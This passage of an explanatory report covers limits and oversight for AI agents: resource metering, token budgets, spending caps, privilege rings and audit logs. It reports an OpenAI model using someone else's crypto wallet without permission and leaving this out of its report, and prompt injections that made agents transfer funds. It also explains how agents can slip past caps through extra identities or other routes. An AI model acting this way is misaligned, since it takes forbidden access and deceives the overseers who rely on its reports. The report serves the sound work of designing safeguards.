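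The deposit matters most when the contractor is anonymous, because the service then has nobody to sue. A contractor who loses a deposit can return under a new name, but has to pay a new deposit each time. The deposit won't deter cheating if someone offers a larger bribe than the service expected, or if the contractor wants to do damage and doesn't care about the money. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia et al., 2026) suggests relying on deposits or reputation for less risky agents and requiring cryptographic guarantees when an agent acts alone and the stakes are high.

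### When the correct answer is the wrong one

A correctly computed answer can still be harmful. Like attestation, these methods do not detect prompt injection. If a supplier hides an instruction to answer "routine" in an order and the model follows it, the contractor can still produce a valid proof, a challenger who reruns the model gets the same answer, and a spot check finds no error.

The proof also covers only the model's input and output text. With Sable, the service has to see all of it, including any standing instructions, or the contractor could add "always answer routine" at the beginning undetected. An agent that keeps its instructions secret could not meet this requirement.

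## Limits on computing power, memory and running time

Agent B could have valid permissions and run exactly the software its owner approved, yet still get stuck in a loop that occupies the host's processor for days. Resource limits guard against this even when no one has reason to distrust the agent.

### Why hosts meter programs instead of predicting them

Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A host therefore can't rely on examining programs in advance to refuse all those that would run forever. To see why, suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program in either case, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

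A host could instead accept only programs without loops. Bitcoin's designers left loops out of its scripting language for this reason, according to *Termination of Ethereum's Smart Contracts* (Genet, Jensen and Sauvage, 2020). But a program without loops can still run for a long time. In a chain of 51 small programs where each calls the next one twice, the last runs 2⁵⁰ times, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At a billion runs per second, that takes 13 days.

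The host therefore gives the program an allowance, subtracts an amount for each step and halts the program when the allowance runs out. It doesn't have to work out whether the program would have finished, but it will sometimes halt one that was nearly done.

### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum measures these charges in gas. Whoever sends a transaction sets a gas limit and a price per unit of gas. *Gas and fees*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the example of a small contract that stores the number 42, with a gas limit of 50,000.

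| Step | Gas charged | Gas left |
|---|---|---|
| Base charge for any transaction | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| Five small operations in temporary memory | 18 | 28,982 |
| Write 42 to permanent storage | 22,100 | 6,882 |
| Stop | 0 | 6,882 |

The sender pays for 43,118 gas and gets the rest back. Gas is priced in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. At 12 gwei per unit, the fee is 517,416 gwei, or about 0.0005 ether. If the protocol sets the base fee at 10 gwei per unit, Ethereum destroys that part of the payment. The other 2 gwei per unit are a tip to the validator, the computer that adds the transaction to the ledger.

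If the sender had set the limit at 40,000 gas, 18,982 would remain after the small operations, too little for the write. Ethereum would halt the contract, undo all its changes and still charge for the full 40,000. A limit of 20,000 would not cover even the base charge, so the network would reject the transaction before running it and charge nothing.

When a transaction runs out of gas, Ethereum reverses all its changes, which prevents a kind of theft. A contract might pay out a customer's balance and then set the balance to zero. If the payment weren't reversed, a customer could supply enough gas for the payment but not for the second step, and withdraw the same money repeatedly.

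A contract can also limit the gas it passes to each contract it calls. If it takes prices from nine outside contracts, an attacker who controls one of them could make that one loop forever and use up the caller's gas. Passing only a small part of the gas to each can prevent this.

Genet and colleagues proved that gas makes every Ethereum contract stop, though they found this surprisingly hard to prove. In Ethereum's formal specification, a contract that calls another isn't charged for the gas it passes on until the call returns. A contract could therefore keep calling itself without using up gas until it reached the limit on how many calls can be open at once. Their computer-checked proof covers this case and assumes only that nearly every operation uses some gas and that the number of open calls is limited.

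The proof does not show that the prices are sensible. Genet and colleagues recount that in 2016 attackers clogged the network with operations that cost far too little gas for the work they caused. Developers raised the price of eight operations in October and of another in November, and each change required an upgrade of the whole system.

### Caps on transactions and blocks

A sender with enough money could once buy nearly all the computation in a block, the batch of transactions that validators add to the ledger at once. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a cap of 16,777,216 gas (2²⁴) per transaction, which took effect in December 2025. The network checks the limit the sender declares, so it can refuse an oversized transaction without running it. Any block that contains one is invalid, so a sender can't get one through by bribing a validator.

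The documentation's examples use a limit of 60 million gas per block, which validators can vote to change. Three transactions of the maximum size fit into such a block. One agent can send all three, and more in the next block, but prolonged flooding quickly becomes expensive because the base fee rises by 12.5% after every full block. In the documentation's example, the fee rises from 2.7 gwei at the 30th block to 10,303 gwei at the 100th, which takes 14 minutes at one block every 12 seconds. All other Ethereum users pay the higher fee during that time too.

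Gas combines computation and storage in one number, although a calculation occupies the validating computers only once and stored data takes up space on them indefinitely. Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, meters the creation of new stored data separately from computation and sharply raises the charge for it, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). Some developers had worried about the effect on existing contracts. The upgrade had no date for the main network when the article was published.

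These limits rule out running a large model on the ledger. An addition uses 3 gas. For each token it generates, a model with 32.5 billion weights needs at least one addition per weight, or 97.5 billion gas. That would fill 1,625 blocks, so a single token would take up Ethereum's entire capacity for more than five hours.

### Limits on ordinary servers

Other hosts count different things, and differ even more in what they do when a program reaches the limit. WebAssembly, listed in the table, is a program format that lets a host run untrusted code isolated from the rest of the machine. Control groups are a Linux kernel feature that applies a quota to a group of running programs.

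| Host | What it counts | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Gas per transaction | Halts the contract, undoes its changes, keeps the fee |
| WebAssembly runtime | Instructions | Halts the program with an error |
| Linux control group, processor | Processor time within a short period, such as 50 of every 100 milliseconds | Pauses the programs until the next period |
| Linux control group, memory | Memory in use | Tries to free memory, then kills a program |
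| Linux control group, processes | Programs running at once | Refuses to start another |
| Cloud account | Resources in use at once, such as virtual processors in a region | Refuses to start more |

Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, calls its allowance "fuel" and charges one unit for most instructions. A program uses the same amount of fuel on fast and slow machines, but its processor time differs. Instruction counts therefore suit cases where several computers have to agree on exactly where a program stopped. Processor time is simpler to measure and works for any program in any language.

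The Linux processor quota in the table would slow agent B to half the speed of one processor but let it run forever. A cloud quota doesn't limit total use either. An account with a quota of 32 virtual processors can keep all 32 busy for years if someone pays the bill. To limit total use, the host needs a deadline or a running count of use that never resets.

A cloud quota restricts an agent that tries to copy itself, since every copy needs a machine. But the quota applies to one account, and customers can ask the provider to raise it. The agent might also open another account or rent machines elsewhere.

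Only Ethereum undoes the work of a program it halts. If the Linux kernel kills an agent that has deleted the old copy of a customer database but hasn't finished writing the new one, the kernel doesn't restore the old copy. So a resource limit on an ordinary server can cause damage unless the agent's developers have planned for an interruption at any point.

### When the model runs somewhere else

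An agent can run up a large bill while hardly using its host's processor. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of them got stuck in a loop of requests for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. Calls to outside services cost $47,000.

A processor quota on the team's own machine would probably not have helped. When an agent uses a model over the internet, its harness sends a request and waits while the provider's GPUs do nearly all the computation. The host can measure only encrypted traffic, whose volume is a poor guide to how much computation the provider did, because a short request can lead to long reasoning that the provider never sends back.

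The host can do better if every call passes through a gateway that the host controls and that holds the password for the model provider. Each reply from the provider includes the number of tokens the call used, and the gateway adds these up. However, Ye and Tan point out that the total for a call is known only once the call is over. Suppose the budget is 50,000 tokens and the agent has used 49,000. If the next call uses 8,000, the agent ends up at 57,000, and the gateway can refuse only the call after that.

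A stricter gateway could reserve tokens in advance. It would allow a call only if

u + p + m ≤ B,

where u is the number of tokens already used or reserved, p is the length of the request, m is the longest reply it will accept and B is the budget. With m set at 2,000, the gateway would refuse the call in the example before it began. This works only if the provider stops at m and counts hidden reasoning towards it. Ye and Tan are cautious here. They class ceilings on cost as approximate, and they list guaranteed reservation of tokens among the features that providers still lack.

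The gateway also misses any model that the agent reaches by another route. If the agent has its own account with a second provider, it can call that provider's models as if it were visiting a website. The host could block every address except the gateway, but then an agent that has to browse the web could not do its job.

A limit on elapsed time avoids this difficulty, because the host can always measure how long the agent has been running. If the $47,000 built up evenly, a one-day deadline would have limited it to about $4,300.

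An agent that runs an open-weight model on its host's own GPUs is easier to meter than one that depends on a model in someone else's data centre. This holds even inside a TEE, where the machine's owner can't read the agent's memory but can still limit how much memory and processor time it gets. So the sealed agents that worry Hu and Rong most may be easier to meter than an ordinary office assistant that uses a remote model.

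### Budgets that agents pass on

Ye and Tan's proposal is to give every agent a contract that states its limits before it starts. Formally, a contract is C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The first three terms describe the input, the required output and the tools the agent may use. The other four decide when it stops:

- R is a set of budgets. Ye and Tan give as an example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work, 10 web searches, 300 seconds of computing and $5. Consumption of each resource, cᵢ, must stay within its budget, bᵢ, so unused searches cannot make up for extra tokens.
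- T is a starting time and a maximum duration.
- Φ is a list of success conditions with weights. The agent has succeeded when the weights of the conditions it meets add up to a threshold.
- Ψ lists the events that end the contract regardless of success, such as an exhausted budget or a cancellation.

When an agent delegates work to other agents, the budgets it gives them may not add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan call this rule a conservation law. Signed permissions don't cap the total in this way. Under the rule, an agent with 100,000 tokens could keep 10,000 in reserve and give three workers 30,000 each. If the first worker finishes after using 20,000, its unused 10,000 return to the agent, which then has 20,000, including the reserve, for a worker that needs more.

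Ye and Tan tested the idea in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Experiment | Task | Limits | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 70 programming problems; one agent writes code and another tests it | 50,000 tokens, 3 rounds | No token limit, 6 rounds | Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461; problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9% |
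| Research | 50 topics; three agents research, analyse and report in turn | 100,000 tokens in all, 6 web searches | No limits | No agent handed out more than it had |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles | 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with no, low or medium reasoning | The three settings with one another | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| Crisis messages | 24 urgent scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | Neither | 23% fewer tokens, similar quality |

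Stopping agents at the token limit probably explains little of the 90% saving in the code review. The limited agents used about 3,500 tokens on average, far below their budget of 50,000, so the limit can rarely have stopped them. They also had half as many rounds, and their instructions kept them informed of how much they had left. Those two differences probably account for most of the saving, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

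Without limits, token use also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 73,000, twice the average. This suggests that a few runaway attempts used most of the tokens. Limits are meant to prevent this, and with them the standard deviation fell to about 3,200. The number of solved problems also fell, from 42 to 37. Ye and Tan report that this drop is not statistically significant, but a test on only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss.

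The research experiment found no violations, but this result was almost guaranteed by design, since the software checks the sum of the budgets when it hands them out. Agents can still use more than their budgets. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. If every agent overshot by this much, the total could exceed the parent's budget even though every allocation was correct. The limits did make the quality of the reports more even, but most of that difference came from a single disastrous report in the group without limits.

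A limit can also be too tight. With a 30-second limit, the agent ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles. If those count as failures, they explain nearly all of the 30% it failed to solve. In the crisis experiment, however, the limits helped an agent finish one task. Without them, an agent kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

Models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight, so Ye and Tan add a monitor outside the model that halts the agent between actions. All eight agent frameworks they compare can cap rounds and running time, and most can cap tokens, but none combines these caps with success conditions and a rule for delegated budgets. An operator can remove the monitor, because it is part of the software around the agent. It becomes a protocol-level constraint only if the host runs it and holds the passwords the agent needs.

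### Microsoft's four privilege levels

A host may also want to set looser limits for an agent it knows well than for an unfamiliar one. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification, borrows an idea from processors, which reserve some instructions for the operating system. It sorts agents into four levels, called rings, with these default limits:

| Ring | Actions it is for | Network | Files | Can start other programs | Tools at once | Requests per second |
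|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Administration of the system itself | Yes | All | Yes | 32 | 100 |
| 1 | Irreversible actions | Yes | All | Yes | 16 | 50 |
| 2 | Reversible actions | Approved addresses | Approved folders | Yes | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | Reading only | No | None | No | 2 | 5 |

An agent's ring depends on a trust score between 0 and 1. New agents start in ring 3. A score above 0.60 admits an agent to ring 2, and ring 1 requires a score above 0.95 and a consensus. No score is high enough for ring 0, where a human engineer has to approve each operation. An agent can also move up temporarily, for five minutes by default and an hour at most. A temporary move to ring 1 requires a score of at least 0.85 and a sponsor. If any check malfunctions, the system must refuse the request.

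Sorting actions by whether someone can undo them is sensible, since mistakes in ring 2 are repairable, but it does little to keep data secret. Reading a payroll database changes nothing, so the ring rules alone would let a stranger do it. The owner needs a separate rule to restrict access.

When an agent delegates work to a child agent, the child may not have a more privileged ring than its parent. This rule resembles Ye and Tan's conservation law, but it limits each child's privilege rather than the total. The request limits also apply to each agent separately, so a ring 2 agent that can make 20 requests per second alone could make 220 together with ten ring 2 children.

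Much of the scheme in the specification also depends on cooperation from other software. To kill an agent, the hypervisor calls a termination routine that someone must have registered beforehand. If the routine is missing, crashes or takes longer than five seconds, the hypervisor records that the agent is still running. It then removes the agent from the kill switch's register, so someone would have to register the agent again before a second attempt. A Linux kernel can kill a program without relying on such a routine. Quarantine is weaker still. Microsoft acknowledges that its reference implementation records which agents are in quarantine but doesn't restrict them.

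The specification has a partial substitute for Ethereum's reversal of unfinished work. If a step in a longer task keeps failing, the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order. This requires a way to undo every step, which doesn't exist for the irreversible actions of ring 1.

### How much harm fits within a limit

A host that measures usage correctly can guarantee that an agent stays within its allowance on that host. The guarantee holds however capable the agent is, and it protects the other customers and whoever pays the bill. But it doesn't limit how much harm the agent can do with each unit it uses. On Ethereum, a simple transfer uses 21,000 gas whether it moves one ether or ten thousand. Alqithami contrasts a mistaken request to a weather service, which returns some wrong information, with a mistaken blockchain transaction, which can lose money permanently, though each is a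 single call.

The Continuations blog post *On-Chain versus Off-Chain Computation, Turing Completeness and Zero Knowledge Proofs* makes a similar objection to the early enthusiasm for gas. It argues that what a program does to the rest of the system matters more than whether it stops, and that in a language as flexible as Ethereum's, the only way to find out what a program does is to run it. A host can safely test the program on a copy of the system, but the real system may have changed by the time the program runs there.

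Limits are more useful against harm that takes a lot of work. An agent that sends spam, copies itself onto new machines or guesses passwords uses resources that the host can measure. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an agent limited to 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of guessing it, unless it can get more attempts under another identity. The limit doesn't stop an agent that finds the code in an email, because it needs only one attempt.

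## Limits on spending and on the rate of actions

Limits on computing power do not control how much money an agent spends, so a host has to track spending separately. It can do this when a payment needs a signature. The agent proposes a payment, and a smart contract that holds the money, or a signing service that holds the key, checks details such as the amount, recipient, asset and running total before approving or rejecting it.

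### A limit in a smart contract

In a smart-contract account, a contract holds the money and its code determines who can withdraw it. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a contract from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets the owner of such an account give an agent an allowance. The owner approves a permission that names the agent, a token, an amount and a period. One sample permission allows 10 USDC every seven days. (USDC is a token designed to be worth one US dollar.)

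According to *Spend Permissions*, a technical reference from the blockchain Base, the contract stores the total the agent has withdrawn in the current period. It rejects any withdrawal that would take that total above the allowance. The total resets to zero at the start of each period, so the agent can use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after.

The contract always sends the money to the agent, which can then pass it on to anyone. The permission therefore limits how much the owner can lose but not who ends up with the money. Each permission also covers only one token, so an agent with allowances worth $100 in each of five tokens can spend $500 in total.

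### A limit at a signing service

A signing service can also check the recipient. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* gives an example with two rules. The first accepts any transaction of up to 1 ether, and the second accepts up to 2 ether if the money goes to a particular address. The service tries the rules in order, applies the first that fits, and rejects any transaction that fits neither. It would therefore sign a payment of 1.5 ether to the address in the second rule but refuse the same payment to anyone else.

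A service can also value different assets in dollars, which a contract can do only if someone records the prices on the ledger. A sample rule in Coinbase's *evm policies* limits each transaction to $100 worth of assets. But the policy engine's criteria for Ethereum payments apply to each transaction separately, so an agent under this rule could send $100 a hundred times. Coinbase also sells wallets for agents that can cap total spending per session, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

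Circle, the company that issues USDC, keeps running totals of an agent's spending. Its sample policy for an agent's wallet allows 100 USDC per transaction, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. The daily, weekly and monthly limits apply over rolling windows. Ripple, another payments company, explains that the service adds up everything that has left the wallet within, say, the past 24 hours, and older payments drop out of the total. An agent that spent its whole daily limit at 23:50 could not spend it again at 00:10. Circle's transfer limits count only USDC, so an owner whose agent holds other tokens needs another rule, such as a list of permitted recipients.

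Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a more thorough design. Before signing, the service makes eight checks:

1. The amount is within the limit for one transaction.
2. The time is within permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on the approved list.
4. The blockchain is on the approved list.
5. The type of operation is on the approved list.
6. The agent has paid under this policy before, if the owner wants to review the first payment.
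7. Enough money would remain in the account.
8. The daily, weekly and monthly totals would stay within budget.

A payment that fails a check goes to the owner, who can still approve it. This makes the limits less rigid, but an attacker could send so many requests that the owner starts approving them without reading. Wang gives the example of 50 requests in half an hour and acknowledges that the design has no defense against this yet.

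The timing of budget checks matters for any signing service. Suppose an agent has 100 left in its budget and sends two requests for 60 at the same moment. If the service checks both before recording either, both pass and the agent spends 120. Wang's service checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, so only 40 is left when it checks the second request.

Wang's service also takes the amount and recipient from the transaction itself, because an agent could describe a payment as 5 for paper when the transaction pays 5,000. It refuses to sign a bare hash, which doesn't reveal what the owner is committing to. Coinbase's service has an operation that signs bare hashes, and no rule can check their contents, so an owner who relies on spending limits should block that operation.

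Wang has built the software but hasn't yet measured how well it works. The targets are to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically and add less than 200 milliseconds to each transaction. The paper includes a plan for testing both.

### Who can change the limit

A spending limit is only as firm as the procedure for changing it. The table compares Coinbase's contract with a typical signing service.

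| | Coinbase's contract | Signing service |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | On the blockchain | On the provider's machines, inside TEEs at Coinbase |
| Who can raise the limit | Whoever holds the account's key | The customer, and the provider that runs the software |
| Who can cut the agent off | The account's owner | The customer or the provider |
| What it covers | Tokens on Ethereum and similar blockchains | Whatever transactions the service signs |
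| If the owner disappears | The allowance continues until its end date | The provider can still refuse to sign |

The contract can limit the agent's spending only if the agent holds its own key and not the account's, because the account's key would let it approve a larger allowance for itself.

Signing services differ in how well they protect the settings. According to Ripple's *configure policies*, only an owner or administrator can create a policy in the company's custody service. Circle confirms each change with a one-time code sent by email, so an agent that can read that inbox could raise its own limit. Wang requires the owner's signature for any change, and also a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget.

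If an agent's operator has vanished, the signing service has an advantage because a court can order the provider to stop signing. The contract keeps enforcing the limit without anyone's help, but nobody can lower the limit if it is too high. The best protection with a contract is a permission that expires soon, because the agent then loses access to the money unless someone renews the permission.

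Neither limit constrains an agent that has its own key and its own money, such as the sealed agents described earlier. Wang likewise states that the design's guarantee does not hold if the agent can access the signing function directly.

### Limits that depend on what the agent did before

A running total is the simplest rule that depends on an agent's history. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a host that also considers how often an agent repeats itself. The host gives each request a risk score, approves scores up to 39, sends scores from 40 to 69 to a person, and refuses anything higher. An ordinary money transfer starts at 35. The host adds 15 if the agent has made the same kind of request on the same resource three times within five minutes, and 20 if it has made more than ten requests within a minute. Earlier refusals can also add points, and after three refusals the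 agent must wait out a cooldown.

In one experiment, an agent requested the same transfer 500 times.

| Request | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 35 | Approved |
| 3 to 10 | 35 + 15 = 50 | Sent to a person |
| 11 to 13 | At least 35 + 15 + 20 = 70 | Refused |
| 14 to 500 | None | Refused because of the cooldown |

The host therefore carried out only 2 of the 500 transfers without human approval. When Fernandez ran the same scoring function with no record of earlier requests, it approved all 500 because each scored 35.

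The second result was inevitable, because without a record every request looks like the first. The experiment confirms that the rules work as written, but it provides little evidence of how they would handle real agents. All 500 requests had the same timestamp, the easiest case to catch. Under the same rules, an agent that made one transfer every three minutes would never make three within five minutes, so it could make 480 a day without review. The thresholds also seem to vary between tests, because in two later experiments the first refusal came at the fourth request.

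The score doesn't depend on the amount or recipient either. Fernandez tested this with a small open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, by giving it weather data that contained a hidden instruction to send 9,999 to an attacker. The model followed the instruction twice, and the host refused both transfers because any transfer involving a restricted resource scores 80. It then refused a legitimate transfer of 50 to a savings account for the same reason. A host would do better to combine these rules with a wallet limit, which does check amounts.

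Fernandez also found a flaw in an earlier version of the rules, which counted all of an agent's requests together. An agent made 11 harmless reads of public data in a minute, and the host approved them all. The agent then requested a transfer involving a sensitive resource, which would normally score 50 and go to a person. The 11 reads added 20 points, so the host refused the transfer.

The corrected version counts requests separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. In a repeat of the test, the transfer scored 50 again, and the host still refused an agent that repeated a single action 11 times. But an agent can now avoid review by spreading its requests across resources. If it can make ordinary transfers from 250 accounts, it can make two from each, or 500 in all, before a third request on any account reaches a person. The cooldown still applies to the whole agent,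 so refusals in one context block harmless work in another.

Checking the history took less than a microsecond per decision, but storing it can be slow. The test system handled about 376,000 requests a second with the history in its own memory, and about 4,200 with the history in a separate database.

### Splitting a budget among many identities

All of these limits apply to a single account or identity, and an agent may be able to get more than one. Suppose a host lets anyone register for $1 and allows each identity to spend $100 a day. Someone who registers 1,000 identities pays $1,000 and can spend $100,000 a day. The fee is due only once, so the same $1,000 allows $3 million of spending over 30 days. Identities that one party creates to pass as many parties are called Sybil identities.

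An attacker who splits spending across several identities still needs the money to spend. Splitting therefore matters most when the limit is meant to protect other people, for example from an agent that launders stolen funds or buys up a token to raise its price. If the limit is meant to protect the agent's owner, a cap on the owner's wallet is enough, however many identities draw on it.

An attacker profits from splitting its spending across identities if each identity earns more than it costs to register. If c is the daily cap, m the profit on each dollar spent and T the number of days before the host blocks the identities, each identity earns c × m × T. With a cap of $100, a profit of 2% and ten days of activity, that is $20. A registration fee of $1 is far too low to make splitting unprofitable. A fee above $20 would be enough, but every honest user would have to pay it too.

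Rules that depend on an agent's history have the same weakness, because someone can get more approvals by creating more agents. Fernandez ran up to five agents together, and each got exactly two approved transfers before its requests went to a person. Fernandez presents this as a strength, because agents that coordinate can do no more than the same agents acting separately. But at $1 per identity, 1,000 agents would get 2,000 approved transfers for $1,000.

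Hosts could respond in several ways, each with a different cost to honest users.

| Measure | What 1,000 identities require | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit of $1,000 each | $1 million, refundable | $1,000 tied up, or $50 a year in lost interest at 5% |
| Proof of personhood | The help of 1,000 people | Loss of privacy, and one cap for all of a person's agents |
| Cap on the source of the money | 1,000 sources that look unrelated | A cap shared with strangers who use the same source |

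A permissionless host can require a deposit for each identity without knowing who anyone is. But if the attacker gets the deposit back, it costs only the lost interest. At 5% a year, a $1,000 deposit costs about 14 cents a day, while each identity in the example earns $2 a day. The deposit would have to exceed $14,600 before lost interest alone made splitting unprofitable. A smaller deposit works if the host can confiscate it, but because each identity has stayed within its limit, the host would need evidence that one party controls them all.

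Proof of personhood gives each person a single credential, for instance after an iris scan or a check of official documents. The attacker then has to recruit people who will lend theirs, and in this example could pay each of them up to $20 without losing money. The requirement shuts out people who can't or won't complete the check, as well as any agent that has no human behind it.

A cap on the source of the money works best when the owner sets it. In Wang's design, an agent's subordinates draw on its budget, so creating more of them doesn't increase the total. One busy agent may use up money that another needs, but this is a small drawback for an honest owner. It is harder for a host to impose such a cap on strangers. The host can trace payments on a public ledger, but thousands of unrelated customers withdraw money from the same exchange. If the host treats the exchange as one source, all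 those customers share a single limit of $100 a day. If it treats each withdrawal as a separate source, an attacker can get around the limit by splitting the money into several withdrawals.

Fernandez suggests counting refusals for each resource under attack, across all agents. This would catch many identities targeting one resource, but it would also lock out honest agents that use it.

### Which rules would have prevented actual losses

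In May 2026 an attacker took about $200,000 in tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's AI assistant. The Russian news site The Insider describes the theft in *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, citing CryptoSlate. The wallet was on Bankr, a service whose AI agent trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted on X. The attacker posted an instruction to Bankr's agent in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The agent followed the instruction and transferred 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned.

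A list of approved recipients would have prevented this theft if the agent could not add to it. A cap on the dollar value of each transfer would have reduced the loss. A cap that counted only USDC would have had no effect. Neither would a rule about repeated requests, because the attacker needed only one transfer. Bankr once had a simpler safeguard that made the agent ignore instructions in Grok's replies, but it was missing from the agent's latest version, so a provider can evidently lose a rule by accident as well as change it on purpose.

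On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets, and it promised to repay all losses. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, though nobody had confirmed the total. The right safeguard depends on the cause, which is disputed. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had tricked the AI agent, as in the Grok case. If so, a recipient list or a spending cap at the signing service would have helped. Austen Allred, one of the victims, suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys. In that case, the signing service's rules would have been useless, because a thief with the keys doesn't need the service. A limit in a smart contract could still have worked, but only if the stolen key was the agent's rather than the account owner's.

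An incident at OpenAI that involved almost no money shows how an agent can avoid a limit on its wallet by using another one. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. It had no permission to collect or spend any, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) reports that when the model couldn't get free tokens, it tried common recovery phrases, the lists of words from which anyone can compute a wallet's keys, and found a wallet it could use. The model then left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

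A cap on the model's own wallet would not have applied, because the payment came from someone else's wallet. A signing service would not have received a request either, since the model could sign with the key it had computed. To prevent the payment, the host would have had to block every route to the blockchain except the signing service.

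## Mandatory transparency interfaces and tamper-evident records

The OpenAI model that used someone else's wallet also left the payment out of its report. Anyone who relies on agents' own reports will miss omissions like this, so a mandatory transparency interface is more reliable if the host writes the record rather than the agent.

### What an agent could disclose

The idea owes much to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which assessed three ways to find out who uses agents, where, how and why. An *agent identifier* shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. *Real-time monitoring* checks for problems as they happen so that someone can intervene. *Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs for investigators to study later.

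An identifier can come with further information, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. It might list the agent's tools, its user and developer, and the results of safety tests on its model. A bank could read the card and turn away an agent with poor security. If an agent took part in a scam, a regulator could use its identifier to find the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

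Monitoring doesn't require a log, because a filter can block a message without storing it. Some cloud providers offer this to business customers who want no records of their conversations. Monitoring suits clear rules, such as a usage cap. Logs are better for harm that emerges slowly, such as bias in an agent that screens job applicants, which may become apparent only after hundreds of decisions.

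The table applies these ideas to agent B, the purchasing agent from earlier sections.

| Disclosure | Example for agent B | Who needs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | B's public key and the company behind it | Suppliers, the payment service | At every request |
| Software version | Hashes of the program and model | The payment service | At the start and after every update |
| Current permissions | Orders from Northway of up to €40 until 10 October | Suppliers, the payment service | At every request |
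| Actions taken | The amount, recipient, time and result of each order | The company, and investigators after an incident | Before and after each action |
| Contact for questions and incident reports | An address that reaches someone at the company | Anyone who deals with B | At all times |

A host can check an agent's identity and permissions with signatures, and its software with remote attestation. The agent's contact is harder to check, because the host can test whether anyone replies but not whether the reply is honest. If an agent has no operator, the only reply may come from the agent itself, so incident reports about it should also go to the host, which can cut off its access.

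Chan and colleagues mainly considered agents that a company runs as a service, since the company already has access to their inputs and outputs. For agents that people run themselves, they suggest that banks and other services could refuse requests without an identifier. They recognise that an agent could avoid this check by using a service's website as a human would. They also worry that users would have to choose among a few approved companies, which might collect far more data than necessary.

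To reduce that danger, Chan and colleagues suggest free certification for independent agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Services could also limit the requirement to risky activities, such as work with pathogens. They do not recommend immediately adopting any of the three measures.

### What deployed agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025.

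| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can recognise | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Shows the user detailed traces of its actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Shows the user only a summary of its reasoning | 6 |

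OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation mentions. Only four of the companies offered substantive corrections or comments, and any of the companies may have changed its practices since.

Agents that resemble an ordinary browser are a particular problem for a mandatory interface, because a website can't demand an identifier from a visitor it takes for a human. Some companies also have a reason not to identify their agents, since they would be at a disadvantage if websites blocked the agents that identify themselves and admitted the ones that don't. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user is like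 a human assistant doing so.

Records of actions are more common than identifiers, at least in research. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public sources on agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But a trace of a call to an outside service doesn't show who authorised the call or whether anyone checked it first.

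In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 57.9% wanted audit logs or other persistent information, and 62.6% called agents only partially or conditionally transparent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record an agent's inputs, its use of tools, the results and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also asks organisations that deploy agents to protect these logs from tampering.

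### How a log makes tampering visible

Whoever controls a machine can delete lines from an ordinary log file. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect the deletion, though it doesn't prevent it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for agents, Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates.

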